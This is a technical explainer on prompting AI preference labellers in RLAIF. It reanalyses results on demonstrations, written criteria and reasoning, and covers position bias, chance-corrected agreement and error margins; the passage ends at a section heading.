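# Examples, written principles and reasoning as ways to steer AI preference labellers

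## What is an AI preference labeller, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An AI preference labeller is a language model that a developer prompts to pick the better of two responses to the same request, so that another model can learn from its choices. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which paid human raters make those choices. Developers used RLHF to train ChatGPT and most other well-known chat assistants, but human comparisons are slow and expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a label from GPT-4 cost about 6 US cents at 2023 prices, and a human label for the same pair of summaries about 67 cents. The estimate excludes the cost of training raters and setting up the machine labelling.

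The quality of an AI labeller's labels depends partly on its prompt. The three main ways a developer can change the prompt are to add worked examples, describe what a good response looks like, and ask the labeller to reason before it chooses. The usual score for comparing these changes is agreement, which is simple but easy to over-interpret. It is the share of pairs on which the labeller picks the same response as a human rater, and Lee and colleagues call it "AI labeler alignment".

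### From labels to a trained model

RLHF starts with comparisons. For a prompt x, the developer samples two responses from a model, and a rater marks one as preferred (y_w, the winner) and the other as not (y_l, the loser). These comparisons train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number r for a prompt and a response. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

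where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other one. Finally the developer trains the policy, the model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty usually holds the policy near its starting point, because a policy free to chase the score can drift into text that the reward model rates highly and people find poor.

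The rater has a part only at the start, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes only that part. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they did so for half of the job. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had a language model produce 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, each under a written principle. One reward model learned from the mixture, and everything after that followed the RLHF recipe. (Constitutional AI also has an earlier stage, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses. No preference labels come into it.)

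They had reasons other than cost. An outsider can learn what the training aims at by reading a short list of principles, but not from tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can read in full and summarize. A developer can also change the aim by rewriting a few sentences instead of hiring raters again.

Lee and colleagues used AI labels throughout, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their labeller was PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023 that is now several generations old, with no special training for labelling. AI labelling is still in use. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and reported that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

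### Inside the labelling prompt

The prompts of Lee and colleagues have up to four parts. The first is a preamble that describes the task. Their "base" preamble for summaries does little more than ask which of two summaries is better, while the "detailed" one first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a few sentences each. The second part is optional and consists of demonstrations, which are solved labelling examples, each with a post, two summaries and the right verdict. A k-shot prompt has k of them, so a zero-shot prompt has none. The third part is the pair to label, with the text it belongs to. The last is a stub such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the natural next token (the unit of text that a language model predicts) is "1" or "2".

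Bai and colleagues use a slightly different prompt. It gives the conversation, then one of sixteen principles drawn at random, then the responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". Under one of the principles, the model should choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Such details can cause mistakes when someone reuses a prompt. For example, with Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt, the model has to pick the *more* harmful response, so the preferred response is the one it does not pick.

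Demonstrations and written guidance both add text to the prompt before the verdict, without changing the procedure. Chain-of-thought, in which the labeller writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, needs a second call to the model. Lee and colleagues replaced the prompt's usual ending with a request to explain which response is better, and let the model write a rationale of up to 512 tokens. They then added the rationale to the prompt, followed by the usual ending, and read off the verdict. Thinking models differ in that their developers have trained them to produce long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

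Written guidance for a labeller can be rating instructions or constitutional principles. Rating instructions describe the criteria that human raters used so that the labeller reproduces human choices, and agreement with human labels is therefore the right test of them. A principle states what the developer wants the better response to be like, and a set of principles makes up a constitution. A principle may depart from existing human labels on purpose. For example, crowdworkers in an earlier project by Bai and colleagues had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, but the researchers now wanted an assistant that engages with the request and explains its objections. A principle that successfully steered the labeller toward such answers could lower its agreement with the old labels.

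*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reprints the instructions that OpenAI gave its raters for scoring single summaries on a seven-point scale, in the project that produced the summary data. The detailed preamble takes its four criteria almost word for word from those instructions. But the raters who chose between two summaries, and so produced the labels in question, used a different list: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the items near the top. The preamble keeps only that list's opening definition of a good summary. The two sets of criteria overlap a good deal, so the difference may not matter much. Still, a labeller could apply the detailed preamble correctly and weigh things differently from the people whose labels it has to match.

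### One label, worked through

Suppose the labeller has to compare response A with response B, and A stands first. The developer does not wait for a written answer but reads off the log-probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. Say these are −0.36 and −1.20. As plain probabilities they are 0.698 and 0.301, and the small remainder belongs to other tokens. Dividing by the sum of the two, an operation called the softmax, gives A a share of

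$$\frac{e^{-0.36}}{e^{-0.36}+e^{-1.20}} \approx 0.70$$

The developer then swaps the responses and runs the prompt again. With B first, A gets 0.45. Averaging 0.70 and 0.45 gives a final label of 0.575 for A and 0.425 for B, so the verdict is A. The pair scores 1 if the human rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B.

A label made of probabilities is a soft label, and Lee and colleagues trained their reward models directly on soft labels. For this pair, the training loss is lowest when the reward model scores A above B by log(0.575/0.425), or about 0.30. A hard label of 1 and 0 would push the two scores apart without limit, even though the labeller found the pair nearly even. Bai and colleagues reported much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They attributed this to the labeller's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often it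 was right. The calibration got worse when they added chain-of-thought.

The model preferred whichever response came first in both orders of the example, choosing A with probability 0.70 and then B with probability 0.55. This is position bias, and the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), measure its strength. A has log-odds of 0.85 when it comes first and −0.20 when it comes second. Half the difference, 0.52, is the effect of coming first, and the mean, 0.32, is the preference for A itself, so position affected the model more than content did. Averaging the two orders cancels most of the position effect and leaves a weak preference for A, whereas hard labels would have given two contradictory answers.

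Using the detailed preamble with chain-of-thought, Lee and colleagues showed the model each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times. The rate was 18% for the largest PaLM 2 model (L), 21% for the middle one (S) and 56% for the smallest (XS). In these inconsistent pairs, the largest model favoured the first response 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models favoured the second 91% and 99% of the time. A single run of the smallest model would have been very unreliable, because order alone decided more than half of its verdicts.

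Later models still often change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, all small or cheap models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, eight zero-shot judges had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the most consistent had 24.4%. Those judges could also declare a tie, which leaves more room for inconsistency.

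Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on a narrower measure, which is how far the share of verdicts for the first position is from one half when each pair is shown in both orders. The figure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The PaLM 2 results convert to roughly 0.08 for the largest model and 0.27 for the smallest. The comparison is loose because the data differ, but it puts the large labeller of 2023 about level with GPT-5.4, a frontier model of March 2026. A model can score near zero on this measure and still change its verdict on many close pairs when the order is swapped, provided that it favours the first position on some pairs and the second about as often on others. Running both orders is still worthwhile, although it doubles the cost of a label.

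### The agreement score

Over D pairs, Lee and colleagues define agreement as

$$z_{acc}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j}=p^{H}_i\Big]$$

Here P^AI holds the soft labels, with one row for each pair i and one column for each response j, and p^H holds the human choices. The bracket equals 1 when the human chose the response with the larger probability, and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on the labeller's confidence, so a correct label with probability 0.575 counts as much as one with 0.99. Two prompts can therefore have the same agreement even when one gives better soft labels to train on.

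Random guessing between two options would match people's choices about 50% of the time, so a raw agreement of 76% has to be judged against that baseline. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw agreement rate and p_e is the rate that guessing alone would produce. If human raters choose the two options equally often, 76% agreement gives a kappa of 0.52, about halfway between guessing and a perfect match. Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement badly overstates skill. On MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons of chatbot answers, their 21 models agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of that gap is probably due to leaving ties out of the raw figure, since 85% agreement on two balanced options would give a kappa of 0.70. The correction doesn't change how prompts rank on the same balanced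 set of pairs.

The 21 models range from an open model from April 2024 to frontier models from early 2026, yet they all score between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same models score from 65% to 96%. Better models score only slightly higher on MT-Bench, most likely because its labels record human taste, on which raters differ.

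### Why 100% is not the target

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured that disagreement on the summary data. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs (±4 points), and hired raters agreed with them on 77% (±2), excluding pairs on which either side was indifferent. Lee and colleagues take their human reference point of 73–77% from these figures. Agreement varied widely with the difficulty of the pairs, from about 65% among researchers on the hardest, where both summaries were samples from one policy, to about 80% on the easiest, where one summary was human-written. When the researchers discussed the pairs, agreement reached about 95%. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater, so part of the disagreement is carelessness or chance.

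Disagreement between raters limits how high a labeller can score against single human labels. Suppose that two random raters agree on 73% of pairs, and that a labeller always gives the majority's verdict. If every pair is equally contentious, each rater sides with the majority 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so the labeller scores 84%. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it scores 73%. Real data fall somewhere between these cases, so a score far above 84% would be a reason for suspicion.

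The best summary prompt of Lee and colleagues reached 78% agreement, which probably puts the labeller about level with people or slightly below. The human figures of 73% and 77% are lower, but they cover pairs at every level of confidence, whereas Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the rater had expressed a strong preference (1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale). OpenAI set its own threshold for high confidence at the point where it expected raters to match researchers 80% of the time, so human agreement on the filtered pairs is probably nearer 80% than 75%.

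### How large a difference must be to count

Changes to a prompt often move agreement by only a percentage point or two, which chance alone could produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for estimating this sampling error. If the n pairs are a random draw from a larger pool, an agreement rate p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Lee and colleagues had between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs for each task. With 3,500 pairs and 76% agreement, the standard error is 0.72 points, and the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points to each side.

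That margin applies to one prompt on its own. If two prompts were each tested on their own 3,500 pairs, the margin on the difference between them would be about 2 points. Testing both on the same pairs gives a smaller margin, because both prompts face the same easy and hard pairs, and only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If a tenth of the pairs change between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/3500), or 0.53 points, and the margin is about 1 point. A tenth is 350 pairs, and a split of 194 gained against 156 lost would just exceed that margin.

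If a fifth of the pairs change, a difference must reach 1.5 points to stand out from noise. A table of totals does not give this share, so readers have to guess it. For the data of Lee and colleagues, a threshold between 1 and 1.5 points seems sensible, and differences of a few tenths of a point are noise. Picking the best of ten or so prompts on one set of pairs further inflates the winner's score, and the formula does not correct for that. Smaller tests need much larger differences. Bai and colleagues checked their labeller on 438 comparisons, where an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points.

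The uncertainty described so far comes from which pairs happen to be in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this from the noise in a model's own answers, which vary from run to run, and finds that the answer noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. A labeller that gives its verdict through log-probabilities, without reasoning, avoids most of the answer noise. Writing a rationale brings it back, because a different rationale might have led to a different verdict. Except in one experiment that averaged over several sampled rationales, Lee and colleagues took the most likely next token at each step, which makes the rationale repeatable but not necessarily typical. Miller advises against turning down randomness to reduce this noise and recommends averaging over several answers instead. Wang also counts prompt formatting as a source of the same noise,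 so a gain from one detailed preamble is weaker evidence about detailed preambles in general than about that preamble.

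## What happened when all three methods were tried on the same human labels?

Lee and colleagues tested demonstrations, detailed criteria and reasoning on the same human labels, and each raised agreement with those labels on at least one of the tasks. But averaged over summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, a prompt that used all three picked the human rater's choice on 71.1% of pairs, the same as a prompt that used none. The methods interfered with one another, and which of them helped depended on the task.

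### The design

The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, tuned to follow instructions but not trained with reinforcement learning. The human labels came from OpenAI's public comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot replies. Anthropic's collection has a helpfulness set, in which raters chose the more informative and honest reply, and a harmlessness set, in which they chose the safer one. Lee and colleagues drew a random 15% of the summary comparisons, then kept those with confident labels. They also drew a random 10% of each Anthropic set. This gave them 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task.

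The dialogue pairs went through no such filter, so they still include close calls. That is probably one reason the best prompt for summaries scores 6 to 9 points higher than the best prompts for dialogue. Prompts can be compared within a task, but the gaps between tasks are hard to interpret.

There are twelve ways to combine a base or detailed preamble, reasoning or no reasoning, and zero, one or two demonstrations. Lee and colleagues tested ten of these prompts, leaving out the two that combined the base preamble with both reasoning and demonstrations. For summaries only, they added an eleventh prompt with the detailed preamble and eight demonstrations. They chose the demonstrations by hand to cover a range of topics.

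The labeller had room for 512 tokens of reasoning, but its rationales for summaries averaged only 61, or two to three sentences. Two of the zero-shot rationales that Lee and colleagues print begin with the verdict ("Summary 2 is better"), so in those cases the labeller had chosen before it began to explain.

The demonstrations also changed how the labeller reasoned. The zero-shot summary prompt contains an instruction to consider the criteria and explain which summary is better. The one-shot prompt includes a demonstration that scores each summary separately on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a sentence justifying each score, and the labeller copies that format. The two prompts therefore differ in both the demonstration and the style of reasoning, and either could cause a drop in agreement.

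These are the full results, as percentage agreement with the human labels:

| Preamble | Demonstrations | Reasoning | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | no | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base | 0 | yes | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Base | 1 | no | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Base | 2 | no | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed | 0 | no | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | 0 | yes | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
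| Detailed | 1 | no | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed | 1 | yes | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Detailed | 2 | no | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed | 2 | yes | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Detailed | 8 | no | 69.8 | – | – |

### The effect of each method with the others held fixed

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of a single method while the rest of the prompt stays the same. The next table lists these differences, in percentage points, for every available comparison. Bold marks effects larger than 1.5 points, a cautious upper limit on what chance could plausibly produce with this many pairs.

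| Added to the prompt | Rest of the prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Base, 0-shot | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Reasoning | Detailed, 0-shot | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning | Detailed, 1-shot | +1.2 | −0.2 | **−1.6** |
| Reasoning | Detailed, 2-shot | +0.5 | +0.1 | **−2.4** |
| Detailed criteria | 0-shot | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Detailed criteria | 1-shot | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
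| Detailed criteria | 2-shot | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Detailed criteria | 0-shot with reasoning | +0.5 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| 1 demonstration | Base | −0.1 | −0.7 | **+2.3** |
| 2 demonstrations | Base | −0.4 | −1.0 | **+2.7** |
| 1 demonstration | Detailed | −1.2 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| 2 demonstrations | Detailed | −1.1 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| 8 demonstrations | Detailed | **−7.6** | – | – |
| 1 demonstration | Detailed with reasoning | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
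| 2 demonstrations | Detailed with reasoning | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Reasoning helped most when the prompt contained little else. It added 1.4 points to the base prompt on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 1.2 on harmlessness. With the detailed preamble, the gains shrank to 0.6, 0.2 and zero. When the detailed prompt also included demonstrations, reasoning lowered the harmlessness score by 1.6 points with one demonstration and 2.4 points with two.

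Demonstrations helped only on harmlessness, by 1.4 to 2.7 points, and only when the labeller did not reason. On summaries and helpfulness, prompts with demonstrations at best tied their zero-shot versions.

Detailed criteria made the least difference. They raised agreement on summaries in all four comparisons, but by more than 0.6 points in only one, and on the dialogue tasks they helped about as often as they hurt. Lee and colleagues suggest that specific guidance helps the labeller with summarisation because the task is complex, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp intuitively. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the detailed preambles also differed between tasks.

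Combining detailed criteria with reasoning gained about a point less than the sum of their separate gains. Adding those gains would put the detailed prompt with reasoning at 78.8% on summaries, 68.9% on helpfulness and 71.3% on harmlessness, but it reached 78.0%, 67.8% and 70.1%. The effects of the two methods may partly overlap, because a request for reasoning can also direct attention to the criteria. For example, the base helpfulness prompt with reasoning has the labeller discuss the helpfulness and honesty of each response before explaining which is better.

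Demonstrations and reasoning conflicted more. On harmlessness, adding two demonstrations to the detailed prompt raised its score by 1.5 points without reasoning but lowered it by 0.9 points with reasoning.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

Lee and colleagues give no significance tests for these figures. Of the 43 effects in the second table, 26 are smaller than 1 point, which is within the margin of error, so they are best treated as zero. Another 12 are between 1 and 1.5 points and may or may not be real.

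Only five effects exceed 1.5 points. Four are on harmlessness, where demonstrations helped the base prompt and reasoning hurt the detailed prompts with demonstrations. The fifth is the drop with eight demonstrations. If no method had any effect, about two of 43 comparisons would still pass a 95% threshold by chance, so the −1.6-point effect is less trustworthy than the gains of 2.3 and 2.7 points.

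Adding reasoning to the base prompt produced an average gain of 1.3 points across the three tasks, with a margin of error of about 0.6 to 0.9 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. The average is stronger evidence than the individual task results because the tasks use different pairs, and averaging over them shrinks the margin of error. Detailed criteria produced an average gain of 0.6 points over the zero-shot base prompt, which is too small to be confident about.

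Claims about how two methods interact need stronger evidence because they compare two differences, each with its own error. This raises the margin of error to between 1.4 and 2.1 points on a single task. On harmlessness, the effect of reasoning was 2.4 points worse with two demonstrations than with none, so that interaction probably isn't noise. The overlap between criteria and reasoning is less certain, because it averages 1.0 point over the three tasks, with a margin of error of 0.8 to 1.2 points.

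Agreement with the human labels on summaries fell from 77.4% with no demonstrations to 69.8% with eight, a drop far outside any margin of error. Most of the drop came after the second demonstration. Lee and colleagues checked that their inputs fitted the labeller's context, so truncation doesn't explain it. But they report this result for only one task and one preamble, and they tried nothing between two and eight demonstrations. The result is a good reason not to assume that more demonstrations are better, but the data are too limited to estimate reliably how many are too many.

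### The best prompt for each task

A different prompt scored highest on each task. The detailed preamble with reasoning and no demonstrations was best on summaries (78.0%), the base preamble with reasoning was best on helpfulness (69.1%), and the base preamble with two demonstrations was best on harmlessness (72.1%). Lee and colleagues used these prompts to label the data for their main training runs.

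Two of the wins are close to ties. On summaries, three other prompts come within 0.6 points of the best one. On harmlessness, all four prompts that have demonstrations and no reasoning score between 71.5% and 72.1%. The evidence is better for demonstrations without reasoning, but these scores are too close to show whether to use one or two demonstrations, or which preamble to put above them. On helpfulness, the best prompt leads the runners-up by 1.3 points, which is weak evidence at best that it works better.

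A developer who wanted one prompt for all three tasks would have done best with the base preamble plus reasoning. It averages 72.4%, the highest of the ten prompts that Lee and colleagues ran on every task. Choosing the best prompt for each task separately raises the average to 73.1%, but some of that 0.7-point gain is luck, because the winners were picked using the same pairs they were scored on. Most of the gap comes from harmlessness, where the base preamble with reasoning scores 1.5 points below the best prompt.

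### Where the paper's text and table disagree

Reasoning raised agreement in all four comparisons on summaries. On harmlessness, it raised agreement in one comparison out of four, made no difference in another and lowered agreement in the other two. The harmlessness results contradict Lee and colleagues' statement in their introduction that reasoning "consistently improves alignment", which they repeated as a key finding on their slides for ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

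They are more careful in the results section, where they write that reasoning "generally" improves agreement and that on the two dialogue tasks it does so only with the base preamble. This matches the table, except for gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points on helpfulness, which are too small to matter. But the text doesn't mention that reasoning lowered agreement by up to 2.4 points on harmlessness.

The text also gives the best prompts' gains over the base prompt as 1.9 points for summaries, 1.3 for helpfulness and 1.7 for harmlessness. The first two are right, but in the table the best harmlessness prompt scores 72.1% and the base prompt 69.4%, a gain of 2.7 points. No prompt in the table has a gain of 1.7 points on harmlessness, so the figure is probably a typing error. It understates the largest gain in the experiment.

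Lee and colleagues further write that agreement on summaries and helpfulness "monotonically decreases" as demonstrations are added. That is true under the base preamble. Under the detailed preamble without reasoning, agreement on summaries goes from 77.4% to 76.2%, back up to 76.3% and then down to 69.8%, while on helpfulness it stays at 67.6% with one demonstration before slipping to 67.3% with two. The exceptions are a tenth of a point or less, but most of the steps down are also within the noise. A safer statement is that demonstrations never helped on these two tasks. (Ten further trials on summaries, each with one randomly chosen demonstration, did not beat the zero-shot base prompt either.)

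Lee and colleagues write that demonstrations improve agreement only on the harmlessness task. But when the labeller also reasoned, agreement on that task was slightly lower with demonstrations (69.9% and 69.2%) than without them (70.1%).

### A larger labeller mattered more than a better prompt

Lee and colleagues also ran the summary task on two smaller versions of the same model. The large version reached 78.0%, the small 73.8% and the extra-small 62.7%. The gaps are all well outside the margin of error.

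The ten summary prompts with at most two demonstrations differ by only 2.3 points on the large model, from 75.7% to 78.0%. Even the lowest of these scores is almost 2 points above the small model's. Only the prompt with eight demonstrations dropped the large model below the small one. A bad prompt could therefore undo the benefit of a larger model, but a good prompt could not plausibly have made up for a smaller one. However, Lee and colleagues report results for the smaller models with only the prompt that had worked best on the large model, and another might have suited them better.

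Position bias may explain much of the smallest model's deficit. Order decided the verdict on 18%, 21% and 56% of pairs for the three models, from largest to smallest. Suppose that, after the two orders are averaged, the models match the human label on half of those pairs, as they would by chance. To produce their overall scores, they would then have to agree with people on about 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs. On that assumption, most of the 11-point drop from small to extra-small comes from pairs on which the model was following position. The assumption is crude, since the average of two contradictory verdicts still holds some information, and the smallest model was probably consistent mainly on the easy pairs.

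A larger labeller costs more to run, but it runs only while labelling the pairs and isn't used in the reinforcement learning that follows. Lee and colleagues conclude that an even larger one need not be prohibitively expensive.

### Evidence from newer models

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have published results for the same prompts and three tasks with a model from 2025 or 2026. Two recent experiments partly overlap with the PaLM 2 one.

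*Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (Li, Peng and Xu, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, as labellers on 3,500 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with each pair shown in both orders. When asked directly for a verdict, Qwen agreed with the human labels on 60.1% of pairs and Llama on 56.8%. Agreement fell to 59.6% and 53.3% with reasoning, and to 51.9% and 50.5% with a rubric (a list of criteria to judge by). The paper did not test demonstrations.

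These results are only weak evidence that reasoning and written criteria both lower accuracy on dialogue. Li and colleagues counted every unreadable or missing verdict as an error, and in the worst of their eight combinations of benchmark and model, reasoning produced a usable verdict for only 74.8% of pairs. On another benchmark the rubric prompt scored 24.8%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests formatting failures more than bad judgement. Their own method, which learns from labelled pairs how to combine several kinds of verdict, scored 99.7% on the Anthropic data with Llama 3.1-8B. That is implausibly high for labels that record the opinions of individual raters, and it casts some doubt on the rest of the results.

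A larger experiment supports the finding that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three levels of prompt. The shortest states only the task. The middle one adds fuller instructions and three or four examples, and the longest adds principles, a step-by-step reasoning procedure and more examples. Because the longest prompt combines all three methods, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and, given the correct answers, marked responses to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, so the experiment did not test preferences between pairs of responses.

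On the marking task, changing the prompt level moved accuracy by 0.4 points on average, changing the model moved it by 1.2, and lowering the models' reasoning effort from medium to low moved it by 0.1. These effects are small partly because average accuracy was 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also treated the models' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, so any mistake that nearly all of them shared was not counted as an error.

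The longer prompts helped with toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. For sentiment, it stayed at about 0.96. Most of the toxicity gain came from a rating scale from −3 to 3, on which models with little guidance gave sentences toxicity ratings that were too high. The examples and instructions seem to have corrected a misreading of the task, which could also explain why demonstrations helped with harmlessness in the PaLM 2 experiment.

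Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that the prompt changed the kind of errors models made, even when accuracy hardly moved. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the models' errors were cases of accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52.4% with the longest. An agreement score cannot reveal this kind of change. Lee and colleagues report only agreement, so a prompt could have changed which pairs PaLM 2 got wrong without affecting their results. On helpfulness, for example, the base and detailed zero-shot prompts scored 67.8% and 67.6%. The verdicts could have been nearly identical, or hundreds could have changed and cancelled out.

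The effect of reasoning would also be harder to isolate today. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low with medium reasoning effort but did not test a condition without reasoning. Anyone who repeated the PaLM 2 experiment on a thinking model would have to turn thinking off for the seven prompts without reasoning, then decide whether to use a short written rationale or the model's own long reasoning for the other four.

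## When do examples in the prompt improve the labels?

Lee and colleagues tested three tasks, and demonstrations raised agreement with human labels only on harmlessness. Demonstrations probably help most when the rest of the prompt leaves it unclear what the labeller's answer is supposed to mean, and do little once the instructions are clear. The evidence for this is patchy, because the most careful experiment on how demonstrations work did not involve preferences, and two studies of AI judges mainly measured how often a judge repeats its own verdict rather than how often it agrees with people.

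### What a demonstration can convey

A solved example shows the labeller the output format, such as a "1" straight after "Preferred Summary=". It also shows what the label means, for instance whether "preferred" refers to the better response or to the one with more of some quality. It can hint at the raters' criterion. If raters chose a vague but safe reply over a detailed and slightly risky one, the labeller can infer that they cared a lot about safety. Every example also has accidental features that the labeller may copy, such as the winning response coming first or being longer.

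Lee and colleagues read the verdict from the probabilities of "1" and "2", so their labeller cannot give an unusable answer and format matters little. It matters more when a model has to write something longer. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, for example, Bai and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so they added examples of both to the prompt.

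A one-shot prompt always contains an accidental pattern, because its only example must have a winner in one position or the other. In the one-shot summary prompt that Lee and colleagues print, the first summary wins. Suppose that this pushes the labeller towards the first position by an amount b in log-odds, and that its preference for response A itself is m. A then has log-odds of m + b when it comes first and m − b when it comes second. Averaging the two probabilities gives A more than one half exactly when m is positive, however large b is:

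$$\sigma(m+b)+\sigma(m-b)>1 \iff m>0$$

If the labeller sees both orders, such a push therefore cannot change the verdict, even if it varies from pair to pair, as long as it is equally strong in both orders of the same pair. It changes only the soft label. For example, if a labeller gives A a probability of 0.70 in first place and 0.45 in second, the average is 0.575. An extra push of 1 in log-odds towards the first position changes these to 0.86 and 0.23, and the average falls to 0.55. So a simple habit of favouring whichever position won in the examples cannot explain why agreement on summaries fell so far with eight demonstrations.

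A developer who runs each pair in only one order lacks this protection and needs to balance the examples. The printed two-shot harmlessness prompt is balanced, since the preferred response is second and longer in one example, and first and shorter in the other.

### Do the labels in the demonstrations matter?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested which features of demonstrations help. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations. One version of the prompt gave the demonstrations their correct labels, and another gave each one a label drawn at random from the possible answers.

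Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even demonstrations with all-wrong labels gave better results than no demonstrations. In three of the four combinations of model and task type for which Min and colleagues give figures, all-wrong labels kept 92% or more of the benefit of correct ones. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on classification, where its score fell by nearly 10 points.

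Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input, as a preference labeller does. When Min and colleagues listed only inputs or only labels, scores were close to those without demonstrations or worse. Most of the benefit came from seeing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and the format in which an answer follows an input. The models could already do the tasks to some extent, and the demonstrations mainly helped them identify the task.

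A preference prompt usually supplies most of what demonstrations would, because the preamble describes the task and the pair to label shows what the inputs look like. Demonstrations would then add the link between particular inputs and particular labels, which contributed least in Min and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that demonstrations should have almost no effect on labels for summaries and helpfulness, which is roughly what happened with PaLM 2.

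There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. None of the 26 datasets consists of preference comparisons, and most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas PaLM 2 had. The averages also hide exceptions, such as a financial sentiment dataset on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that systematically reversed labels lower classification scores substantially. Reversed labels may do more harm because they all fit the same wrong rule, whereas random labels contradict one another, so a model may fall back on what it already knows.

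When demonstrations include reasoning, its relevance to the problem may matter more than its correctness. Min and colleagues describe experiments by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on worked solutions to problems such as maths questions. Pairing a problem with the solution to a different one hurt performance significantly, but solutions with wrong equations did much less harm than one would expect. A preference labeller might similarly copy the layout of a rationale without learning much from the judgements in it. That would fit with PaLM 2 copying the scoring format of its one-shot summary example.

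### Why did demonstrations help only on harmlessness?

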